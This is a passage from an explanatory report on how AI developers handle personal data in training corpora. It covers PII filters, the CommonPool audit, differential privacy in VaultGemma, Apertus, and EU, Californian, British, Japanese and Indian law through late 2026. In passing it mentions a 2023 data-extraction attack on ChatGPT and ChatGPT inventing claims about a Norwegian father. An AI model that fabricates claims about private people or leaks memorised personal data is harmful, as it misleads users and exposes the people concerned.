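The filter also did worse on unfamiliar material. On artificial medical consultations and legal questions, its recall was 79.5% and its precision 41.4%. The precision was low partly because the test counted only details about the person asking as correct, so flagging anyone else's details was an error. After the filter was trained on a tenth of that dataset, both figures rose to about 96%. Developers can therefore adapt a detector to one kind of document, but a crawl of the open web includes many kinds.

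OpenAI states that Privacy Filter does not guarantee anonymisation. Health is not one of its eight categories, so the filter would leave tuinfluiter58's diagnosis in place. OpenAI says it uses an adapted version of the filter in its own work, but it does not name the filter it applied to the training data in its summary for GPT-6 Astra.

Blocklists work on whole sites. OpenAI, for example, uses a US government list of piracy markets to help decide which sites to exclude, but this protects copyright more than privacy. Sorting sites by subject is also imprecise. Hong and colleagues looked for children's data on 493 sites that an internet company had classified as safe for children. More than a third of the images came from a forum for radio-controlled models, and most of the images they examined showed toys or cartoons. They did find children's passports and birth certificates, but these often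 came from news sites and blogs, which a list of children's sites would not include.

Google and Anthropic both mention deduplication, which reduces memorisation but can miss reworded copies. In its current notice, Anthropic also mentions "randomizing certain sequences" to make a model less likely to reproduce its training data, but does not explain which sequences or measure the effect.

### What remained in CommonPool

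For most commercial corpora, nobody outside the company can count what the filters missed. Outsiders can do this for CommonPool because its curators published it in 2023, for research on image models. It consists of 12.8 billion images with captions, which the curators found through Common Crawl's archives from 2014 to 2022. People have downloaded CommonPool and its subsets more than two million times, and the licence allows commercial use.

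The curators removed images that software flagged as sexually explicit, and the standard download script blurs faces that a detection program finds. The curators warned that sensitive data were probably still present. In April 2025 Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, about 12.8 million entries, to see what sensitive data remained.

Researchers found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates in CommonPool. Neither of the curators' filters was designed to catch these. One man appeared to have posted a military document with a social security number on his own social media account, but the copy in CommonPool came from a different site, so deleting his post would not have removed it.

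The researchers searched for words such as "curriculum vitae" and found 3,634 images that they could still download, of which 805 showed a legible résumé that was not obviously fake. They matched 168 of these résumés to real people online, accepting a match only if at least three details agreed, such as employer, city and year of graduation. From this, they estimated that the whole dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés. Some résumés disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

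To test the blurring, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the curators' program had found none. They checked these by eye and confirmed that 854 showed human faces; the others were drawings or errors. At that rate, between 100 million and 119 million images in CommonPool show faces that the standard download does not blur. Most of these faces are tiny, and identifying someone from the face alone would be difficult, but 52 of the 854 images also came with a name.

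These are minimum figures, since the researchers searched mainly in English and counted only what their tools had flagged first. They cover images, so they don't show how many identity numbers a text corpus contains. But OpenAI and Anthropic also use Common Crawl. A company that relies on one automatic filter, without checking by hand for what it missed, has little basis for saying what personal data remains.

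### Differential privacy

All these filters have to recognise personal data before they can remove it. Differential privacy takes another route and limits how much a model can learn from any one piece of text, whatever it contains. Suppose D and D′ are two training corpora that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

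Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome only by a limited factor, apart from a very small allowance δ. The two numbers ε and δ are the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection.

The developer calculates separately how each record would change the model's parameters and caps the size of each change. The developer then adds the changes together and mixes in enough random noise to hide whether any single record was in the training data. The noise also obscures some of what the model was supposed to learn.

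Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start, on the same mixture of data as the Gemma 2 models. Its privacy budget is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Many developers apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune a finished model. *VaultGemma* warns that this can create "a false sense of security", because the far larger body of text from the original training gets no protection.

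Suppose a model that never saw Mia Müller's seven-digit telephone number would produce it by chance once in ten million attempts. If the number occurred in one training sequence, the budget guarantees that the model would produce it at most e², or about 7.4, times as often, which is still less than once in a million attempts.

However, the guarantee applies to each sequence rather than each person, so it covers a remark that someone made once but not a signature under hundreds of forum posts. If Müller's number occurs in several sequences, the factor multiplies each time. With two sequences it is about 55, and with eight the limit on the probability is about 89%, which gives little protection. These are worst-case figures, and the model may do much better in practice. The developers tested whether VaultGemma could continue passages from its training data and detected no memorisation.

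Differential privacy reduces accuracy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares VaultGemma with two ordinary models of similar size, Google's newer Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. It measures accuracy with FactScore, which splits a text into single claims and calculates the percentage that a reference source supports.

| Topics | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | VaultGemma, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
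|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 51.9 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Science | 50.4 | 39.5 | 39.1 |

On science, VaultGemma was about as accurate as GPT-2, a model from six years earlier. GPT-2's low score on AI is less informative, because its training data predate most of today's AI. The gap of about 9 to 11 points between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is not due to privacy alone, because the two models learned from different data. The VaultGemma team acknowledges a loss of performance and expects better methods to reduce it. VaultGemma, with 1 billion parameters, is also tiny by current standards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do not mention differential privacy in their summaries for the much larger models in the table above.

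### Apertus

Swiss universities tried a different combination of measures. *Apertus* describes two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. The developers used only openly available data, about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, about 40% of it non-English. One of the project's advisers works at Vischer, the law firm whose blog proposed judging a model's anonymity from the perspective of its users.

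The developers applied current robots.txt blocks to older crawls and replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders. They replaced only details with a fixed format, so names and illnesses stayed in the text.

Their third measure, the Goldfish loss, uses a fixed rule to select a small share of the tokens in each passage, which the model is not trained to predict. Because the rule depends on the preceding words, exact copies of a passage always have the same gaps, and the model cannot learn to recite the passage from beginning to end. This largely prevented verbatim recall in tests with texts that the developers had planted up to 128 times. But a copy with different wording or layout can have different gaps, and a model may still learn the facts in a passage that it cannot recite. The method therefore suits copyright better than personal data, where a fact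 such as a diagnosis matters more than the exact wording.

The larger Apertus model did about as well on general tests as Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, averaging 67.5 on a set of language and reasoning tasks compared with Llama's 67.3. Because these are two different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the opt-outs as the experiments with FineWeb-Edu did. It also doesn't show that Apertus is close to today's best commercial models. But it is good evidence that a developer can respect opt-outs, document its sources and still produce a usable model. AIAL gave the Apertus summary an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, well above the grades of any of the five large companies.

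### Questions about private individuals

A chatbot may decline to discuss a private person because it learned nothing about them or because its developer trained it not to. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) said the company used written principles to train Claude not to repeat personal data from the training corpus, "even if prompted". One principle was to prefer the response with "the least personal, private, or confidential information belonging to others".

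Anthropic has since replaced that notice with one that lists privacy among the values Claude "may need to weigh up" when it responds to a request. This claim is weaker and more believable than the earlier one. Anthropic does not say in either notice how often Claude declines such questions, or whether it treats questions about a local teacher differently from questions about a minister. The 2023 extraction attack on ChatGPT showed that a refusal is poor evidence about what a model has memorised.

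If a company does leave private individuals out of its training data, its model may still make up answers about them instead of indicating that it has no information, as ChatGPT did about the Norwegian father. Staufer's tests fit this concern because models had less information about lesser-known people, but the tests did not measure whether models made up answers.

Part of this imbalance exists in the data before any filtering. In their sample of CommonPool, Hong and colleagues found about 113,000 entries that mentioned a celebrity. Most of these celebrities came from the United States or the United Kingdom, and Donald Trump appeared more than twice as often as anyone else. A model trained on such data has many examples from which to learn accurate information about him, but perhaps only one for someone little known, such as a Dutch gardener.

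Differential privacy makes rare facts harder to learn by design. Its guarantee applies equally to a telephone number and a village's founding date if each occurs only once in the training data. The lower FactScores are consistent with this, but that test did not cover private individuals. It is an open question whether VaultGemma generates more false claims about private individuals than an ordinary model does, or has simply learned less about them.

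Removing identifying details can also have little effect on a model's performance, but the model may still infer sensitive information about people. CommonPool's curators trained image models with and without blurred faces, and the models performed similarly on their tests. The models trained on blurred faces could still guess people's race and gender much better than chance. The curators suggested that the models used clues elsewhere in the images, or that the blurring had missed some faces. Hong and colleagues' count makes the second explanation plausible.

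### Languages and regions

Meta justifies using Europeans' posts by claiming that they help its assistant adapt to regional customs. Its transparency page says that public content from its products helps make its models "contextually aware". This is reasonable, since people write differently on Facebook than in newspapers, and a model trained without Flemish small talk may well misinterpret it.

But Meta offers no measurement there. It could train two models on equal amounts of text, one with European posts and one without, and test both on slang, humour and local knowledge. A third model, trained only on posts from people who had agreed to their use, would show whether Meta needed everyone else's. That comparison bears directly on the legal test of necessity, and Meta is one of the few companies with the data to run it.

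The available evidence is mixed. Apertus covers many languages even though its developers had no private access to a social network's posts, so a developer does not need such posts to teach a model Dutch or Romansh. But its general test scores are little evidence of how well it handles slang. Fan and colleagues found in experiments that leaving out a source can hurt a model's specialised knowledge even when its average scores hardly change, and the same could be true of regional speech. Anthropic says it deliberately includes smaller languages such as Basque and Breton, but does not say how much text it has in each or how well Claude handles them.

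Filters can add to the differences between languages. In OpenAI's tests on artificial text, its Privacy Filter found 93% of personal details in Portuguese but 80% in Hausa, a West African language. Precision in Hausa was 72%, so more than a quarter of what the filter marked was not personal data. A developer that applied it unchanged to a web corpus would leave more of Hausa speakers' personal details in the training data than of Portuguese speakers'. It would also delete more of the ordinary Hausa text that the model needs to learn the language.

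## How legislators are redrawing the line: 2024 to December 2026

The rulings and guidelines described so far all interpret a definition of personal data that the EU adopted in 2016. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing that definition as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Commission presented the package as a simplification that would preserve existing protection.

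The amendments become law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the 27 national governments, agree on a text. Each adopts its own position first, and then they negotiate. The Council adopted its position on 21 October 2026, after nearly a year of drafts. Parliament had not adopted one by early December.

### What the Commission proposed

The Commission wanted to add three sentences to Article 4(1). The Council of the EU's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), reprints them. Under the first two, information is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person with the means it is reasonably likely to use, even if someone else can. The third adds that the information does not become personal for that organisation "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" has such means.

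The Commission described this as a clarification based on the CJEU's case law. The first two sentences resemble the relative approach in *EDPS v SRB*, but the third goes further. For example, a data broker might hold coded support chats that it cannot decode and sell them to an advertising company that can match them to its own customer records. Under the judgment, the sale is a transfer of personal data, so the broker needs a legal ground for it. Under the Commission's recital, the chats would be personal "only for those third parties" who can identify the customers, so the GDPR would bind the advertising company but not the broker.

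The Commission also wanted the power to decide, through detailed rules called implementing acts, when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain organisations. That would have given data protection authorities less influence over which data the GDPR covers.

A new Article 88c would have expressly allowed companies to rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, unless people's interests outweighed the company's or another law required consent. The recitals list factors for weighing these interests, including people's reasonable expectations and whether the AI benefits them and society. They also suggest safeguards, such as respecting technical signals against AI use and giving people "an unconditional right to object", which would be stronger than the conditional right in Article 21.

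The Commission proposed an exception to Article 9's ban on processing special category data, which would mean developers no longer need to argue that they resemble search engines. A developer would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, for example because it required re-engineering the model, the developer could keep the data but would have to stop them from appearing in the model's output or reaching third parties.

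This fallback suits a company that keeps its weights secret, but hardly one that publishes them, because filters do not protect published weights. If the EU adopted the exception, the Hamburg Commissioner's view that models contain no personal data would be difficult to maintain, because the exception requires developers to remove sensitive data from the model as well as from the dataset.

The Commission also proposed two less prominent changes that matter for training. One would define scientific research to include work with a commercial aim. Under the GDPR, reusing data for research generally counts as compatible with the purpose a company collected it for, so an AI company might have argued that training was research. The other would treat "overly broad and undifferentiated" access requests as excessive, which would let companies refuse them. A person who asks an AI company for everything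 it holds about them often cannot be more specific, because the company has not disclosed which sites it copied.

### How the Council rewrote the proposal

On 11 February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS adopted Joint Opinion 2/2026 on the proposal. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they opposed the new definition because of its effect on pseudonymised data. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, said the changes "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

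Both bodies had argued unsuccessfully against the relative approach in *EDPS v SRB*. The EDPB accepted that approach in its July draft guidelines but still disagreed with the Commission about later recipients. On that point, the Court's judgment supports the regulators.

The governments dropped the new definition in their first draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* reports that they also deleted the article on implementing acts. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed both deletions and the removal of the new definition of research.

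In later drafts, the Council also moved the AI provision out of the articles. Under a recital in the June text, processing personal data for AI "may be regarded as carried out for a legitimate interest", but only "where appropriate". Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own. Companies were already relying on legitimate interest, so this version would have changed little.

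The June draft also contained a new article on pseudonymisation. To decide whether someone is identifiable, a company would have to consider the means likely to be used "either by the controller or by another person", including singling out. Recital 26 of the GDPR already sets this test, and the Council would have moved it into a binding article. If a company protected pseudonymised data well enough, the data could be anonymous for a recipient. But if that recipient passed the data to someone able to identify people, it would be personal data for both of them. The Council therefore followed the CJEU where the Commission had departed from it.

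Under the June draft, the EDPB would hold a public consultation and then explain which techniques make pseudonymisation and anonymisation effective. This would replace the Commission's implementing acts. Companies would still have to prove that recipients could not identify anyone.

The Council also narrowed the exception for sensitive data. It would cover only "incidental and residual" processing, and a developer could keep such data only if erasing them was technically impossible or took manifestly disproportionate effort. The exception would not cover sensitive data that people give an AI system while using it. If someone told a chatbot about their mother's dementia, the company could not easily treat the diagnosis as incidental when it later trained on the chat.

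### The October mandate

Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July 2026 and restored the AI provision as Article 88bis. On 21 September, noyb published the leaked text and a critical article, *AI* (2026). Two days later, in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), the European teachers' unions (ETUCE) urged governments to reject the provision.

Several governments also objected. According to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data, and then to anonymise the data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should not contain rules for one particular technology. Germany blocked a vote in late September and proposed exempting some companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR altogether.

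The member states' ambassadors discussed a compromise on 7 October but did not adopt it. Two weeks later they agreed on a text with stronger protection for trade secrets, which Germany had demanded (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The text, document 14756/26, is the Council's mandate for negotiating with Parliament.

The mandate leaves the definition in Article 4(1) unchanged. Rijo nevertheless describes it as a relative definition, because a new Article 25a on pseudonymisation has much the same effect. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), pseudonymised data are not personal under that article for a third party that cannot identify the people in them. If that party passes the data to someone who can, it is processing personal data again. A contractor working on another company's behalf always remains subject to the GDPR.

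These rules are close to those in the EDPB's July draft guidelines, but unlike the guidelines, an article of the GDPR would bind courts and companies.

Cornelißen explains that Article 88bis would let a company rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI without asking for consent. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply whichever legal ground the company chose. Article 21 now covers mainly processing based on legitimate interest or a public task, so this would slightly extend the right to object. But the right would still be weaker than the unconditional one in the Commission's recitals.

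Reports conflict on how Germany voted. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Tomas Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate. But noyb's *AI* (2026), dated 23 October, states that the Council approved the AI provision "with the support of Germany and other EU powerhouses". In September, a month before the vote, noyb had described the provision's backers in nearly the same words.

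Both accounts may be right, because Germany could have supported Article 88bis and still voted against the whole mandate. The objections Rudl attributes to Germany, such as the lack of an impact assessment and the waiting period for cookie banners, have nothing to do with AI training. His account is more specific about the vote itself.

### Three datasets under three versions of the law

The table compares how the GDPR would apply to three kinds of training data under current law, the Commission's proposal and the Council's mandate.

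| Dataset | Current law | Commission's proposal | Council's mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts that a developer scrapes | Usually personal data. Legitimate interest possible, case by case. Sensitive data only under disputed exceptions | Usually personal data. Legitimate interest expressly available for AI. Exception for leftover sensitive data | As the Commission proposed, but with a narrower exception for sensitive data |
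| Pseudonymised chats that a developer buys | Anonymous only if neither the developer nor likely later recipients can identify customers | Not personal data if the developer itself cannot identify customers | Close to current law, now in a binding article |
| A platform's old user posts | Personal data. Legitimate interest possible, and accepted by one German court in urgent proceedings | Personal data. Legitimate interest expressly available, with an unconditional right to object among the suggested safeguards | Personal data. Legitimate interest expressly available, with the right to object under Article 21 |

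The new definition would have made little difference to scraped posts, because the developer itself can often identify who wrote them. A platform can identify its account holders, so its users' posts are personal data under all three versions.

The definition matters most for the purchased chats. Even if the company has cleaned them so well that it cannot identify anyone, its finished model might repeat a story that a customer's colleague recognises. Current law and the Council's mandate both require the company to take that colleague into account. The Commission's third sentence would have given the company a good argument that it could ignore what the model's users know.

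None of the versions would help a buyer that skipped the cleaning, because it could find some of the customers itself with a web search.

Article 88bis is more important than the definition of personal data for scraped posts and old platform posts, which are also the larger sources of training data. The governments rejected the change that would have taken some purchased data out of the GDPR, but accepted one that makes it easier to justify using public posts under the GDPR.

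### How much Article 88bis would change

noyb argues that the provision would make processing personal data for AI automatically lawful, because the law would presume that a company's interest outweighs people's rights. It would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and posts and chats from decades ago. In noyb's view, the references to existing safeguards add nothing, since those duties would apply anyway.

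Cornelißen instead argues that the company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, because the article refers to Article 6(1)(f). This seems the better reading, and under it the company would also still have to show that it needs the data. Article 88bis would then establish only that developing AI is a legitimate interest. The EDPB accepted this in 2024, and companies seldom have trouble proving it.

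noyb's concern about how courts would use the article is more convincing. The Cologne court gave great weight to the EU's general aim of becoming a leader in AI when it ruled for Meta. A judge would probably give at least as much weight to an article of the GDPR that names AI development as an acceptable reason for using personal data. The balancing test would remain, but people would find it harder to win.

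The article is also broad because it covers operating AI as well as training it. noyb warns that companies could invoke it for any project with an AI component. A bank looking for customers who might be about to divorce could cite Article 88bis if it used an AI model but not if it used an ordinary statistical program, although the intrusion would be the same. This difference in treatment is a practical reason for the three Baltic and Balkan governments' objection to rules for a single technology.

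Industry groups had the opposite complaint for most of the year. In *Digital omnibus* (2026), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the Commission's proposal partly because it addressed uncertainty about pseudonymisation, but considered most of the package an administrative clean-up. Technology and medical device associations warned governments in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* not to weaken the proposal. The Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, called the Council's retreat a step in the wrong direction.

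*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) objects that by June much of the reform had moved into recitals and future EDPB guidance, so the Council's version would change less than the Commission's and strengthen the EDPB. This is a fair concern for a company that buys pseudonymised data. The EDPB, which opposed the relative approach in court, would explain when that approach applies, and a company that disagreed might wait years for a judgment.

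Article 25a partly answers that objection by writing the relative approach into law, but it does not give companies certainty about a particular dataset. Whether a buyer can identify the people in ten million chats depends on what those people wrote, which no legal definition can settle in advance.

The two sides also disagree about who would benefit. Supporters of the proposal expect that easier access to data would help European companies compete. noyb replies that most European companies have neither the data nor the capital of their American competitors, so the change would mainly help Google, Meta and Microsoft. noyb's argument is hard to dispute for old user posts, because a new company has no archive to train on. The large companies have less of an advantage with scraped text, since anyone can download Common Crawl, although training a large model is still expensive.

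### Where Parliament stands

The two members leading Parliament's work on the package disagree about its purpose. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, has ruled out compromises on data protection and doubts that weakening it would make Europe more competitive. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), wants real deregulation and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data, Ströbele Romero reports.

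Salla shares part of noyb's worry about American companies. She would prefer European data to stay with European companies, and wants the EU to raise the subject in trade talks so that American companies at least have to pay. Article 88bis contains no such condition, and the GDPR does not distinguish between companies by nationality.

Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026. It largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Kaljurand counted more than 1,500 amendments from other members in response. Rijo reports that noyb classed 248 of the EPP's amendments as weakening privacy.

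Kaljurand expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only then. In March, national leaders called for agreement on all the EU's simplification packages by the end of 2026, but the data rules will miss that deadline. EDRi wants Parliament to reject the package completely. Its paper *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published after the first Council draft, calls this the safest way to protect Europe's digital rules.

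### Public posts in California, Britain, Japan and India

Legislators elsewhere draw the line in different places, particularly for information that anyone can read online.

The California Consumer Privacy Act covers information that a business could reasonably link to a person or household. It exempts publicly available information, including anything a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public. If tuinfluiter58 lived in California, the Act would probably not cover the post about Parkinson's disease, and a developer could scrape it without giving the author a chance to object.

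In September 2024 California adopted AB 1008, which added to the Act a list of formats in which personal information can exist, including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The Act is therefore clear that a model can contain personal information, a point on which Hamburg and the EDPB disagree. The exemption for public information still applies, so a model that has memorised a person's public post generally does not contain personal information for that reason, though it can if it has memorised the same person's private chat as a customer.

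California also makes contracts part of its legal definition of deidentified data, while the EDPB treats contractual promises only as a supplement to technical protection. A company that sells deidentified data must publicly commit not to re-identify anyone and must bind the buyer by contract to the Act's requirements. The contract is not enough on its own, because the data must also be of a kind that nobody could reasonably link to a person.

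The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's definition when it left the EU. A Conservative government bill would have made identifiability depend more on the means available to the controller and likely recipients, but it lapsed before the July 2024 election. The next government did not change the definition in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

That Act does list "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people, for which an organisation can skip the balancing test. AI training is not on the list. The British example supports the narrower reading of Article 88bis, because it shows how a legislature can remove the balancing test when it means to.

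Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information covers information that identifies a living person, either by itself or when easily combined with other data. Companies normally need consent to acquire sensitive information, such as someone's medical history, unless the person has made it public. In June 2023 the Japanese regulator warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive information for training without consent. In 2025 it proposed dropping some consent requirements for data that companies use only to produce statistics, and it counted some AI development as this kind of use.

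Under Japanese law, a company that cannot link data to people but expects a recipient to do so must confirm that those people have consented before it supplies the data. This is stricter than the Commission's proposal, under which the sender of such data would have had no duties, and it puts the responsibility on the company that can still decide not to send it.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. The Act gives the example of someone who posts her views on social media. For other data, India has no general equivalent of legitimate interest, so a company will usually need consent. The main duties take effect in May 2027.

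### One model for every country

A company can apply different rules to people in different countries while it is still choosing its training data. A platform knows roughly where its users live, so X could promise to exclude certain posts only for its European users. But a scraped page seldom shows where its author lives, and its language and website are unreliable clues, since a Dutch gardener may write in English on an American forum. Excluding all Dutch text would also remove writing by people in Suriname and make the model worse at Dutch.

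After training, a developer can't separate what a model learned from each country's data. It can filter a chatbot's answers differently for users in Europe, but the weights are the same everywhere and were trained on the whole corpus. A developer that wants to use one model for all its markets has to follow the strictest rule for all its data, find and remove the data that rule covers, or keep the model out of the strictest markets. California's exemption for public posts is therefore of limited use to a developer that also offers its model in Europe.

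Suppose three women called Mia live in Germany, California and India, and each has a cousin who mentions her operation in a public post. In Germany, the post contains health data that Mia did not make public herself, so the developer needs both a legal ground and an exception under Article 9. In California, the post is probably exempt if Mia told her cousin about the operation without restricting who else could know. India's exemption does not apply because the cousin published the information, so from May 2027 the developer will generally need Mia's consent. All three posts may reach the developer in the same download of Common Crawl, with no indication of where each Mia lives.
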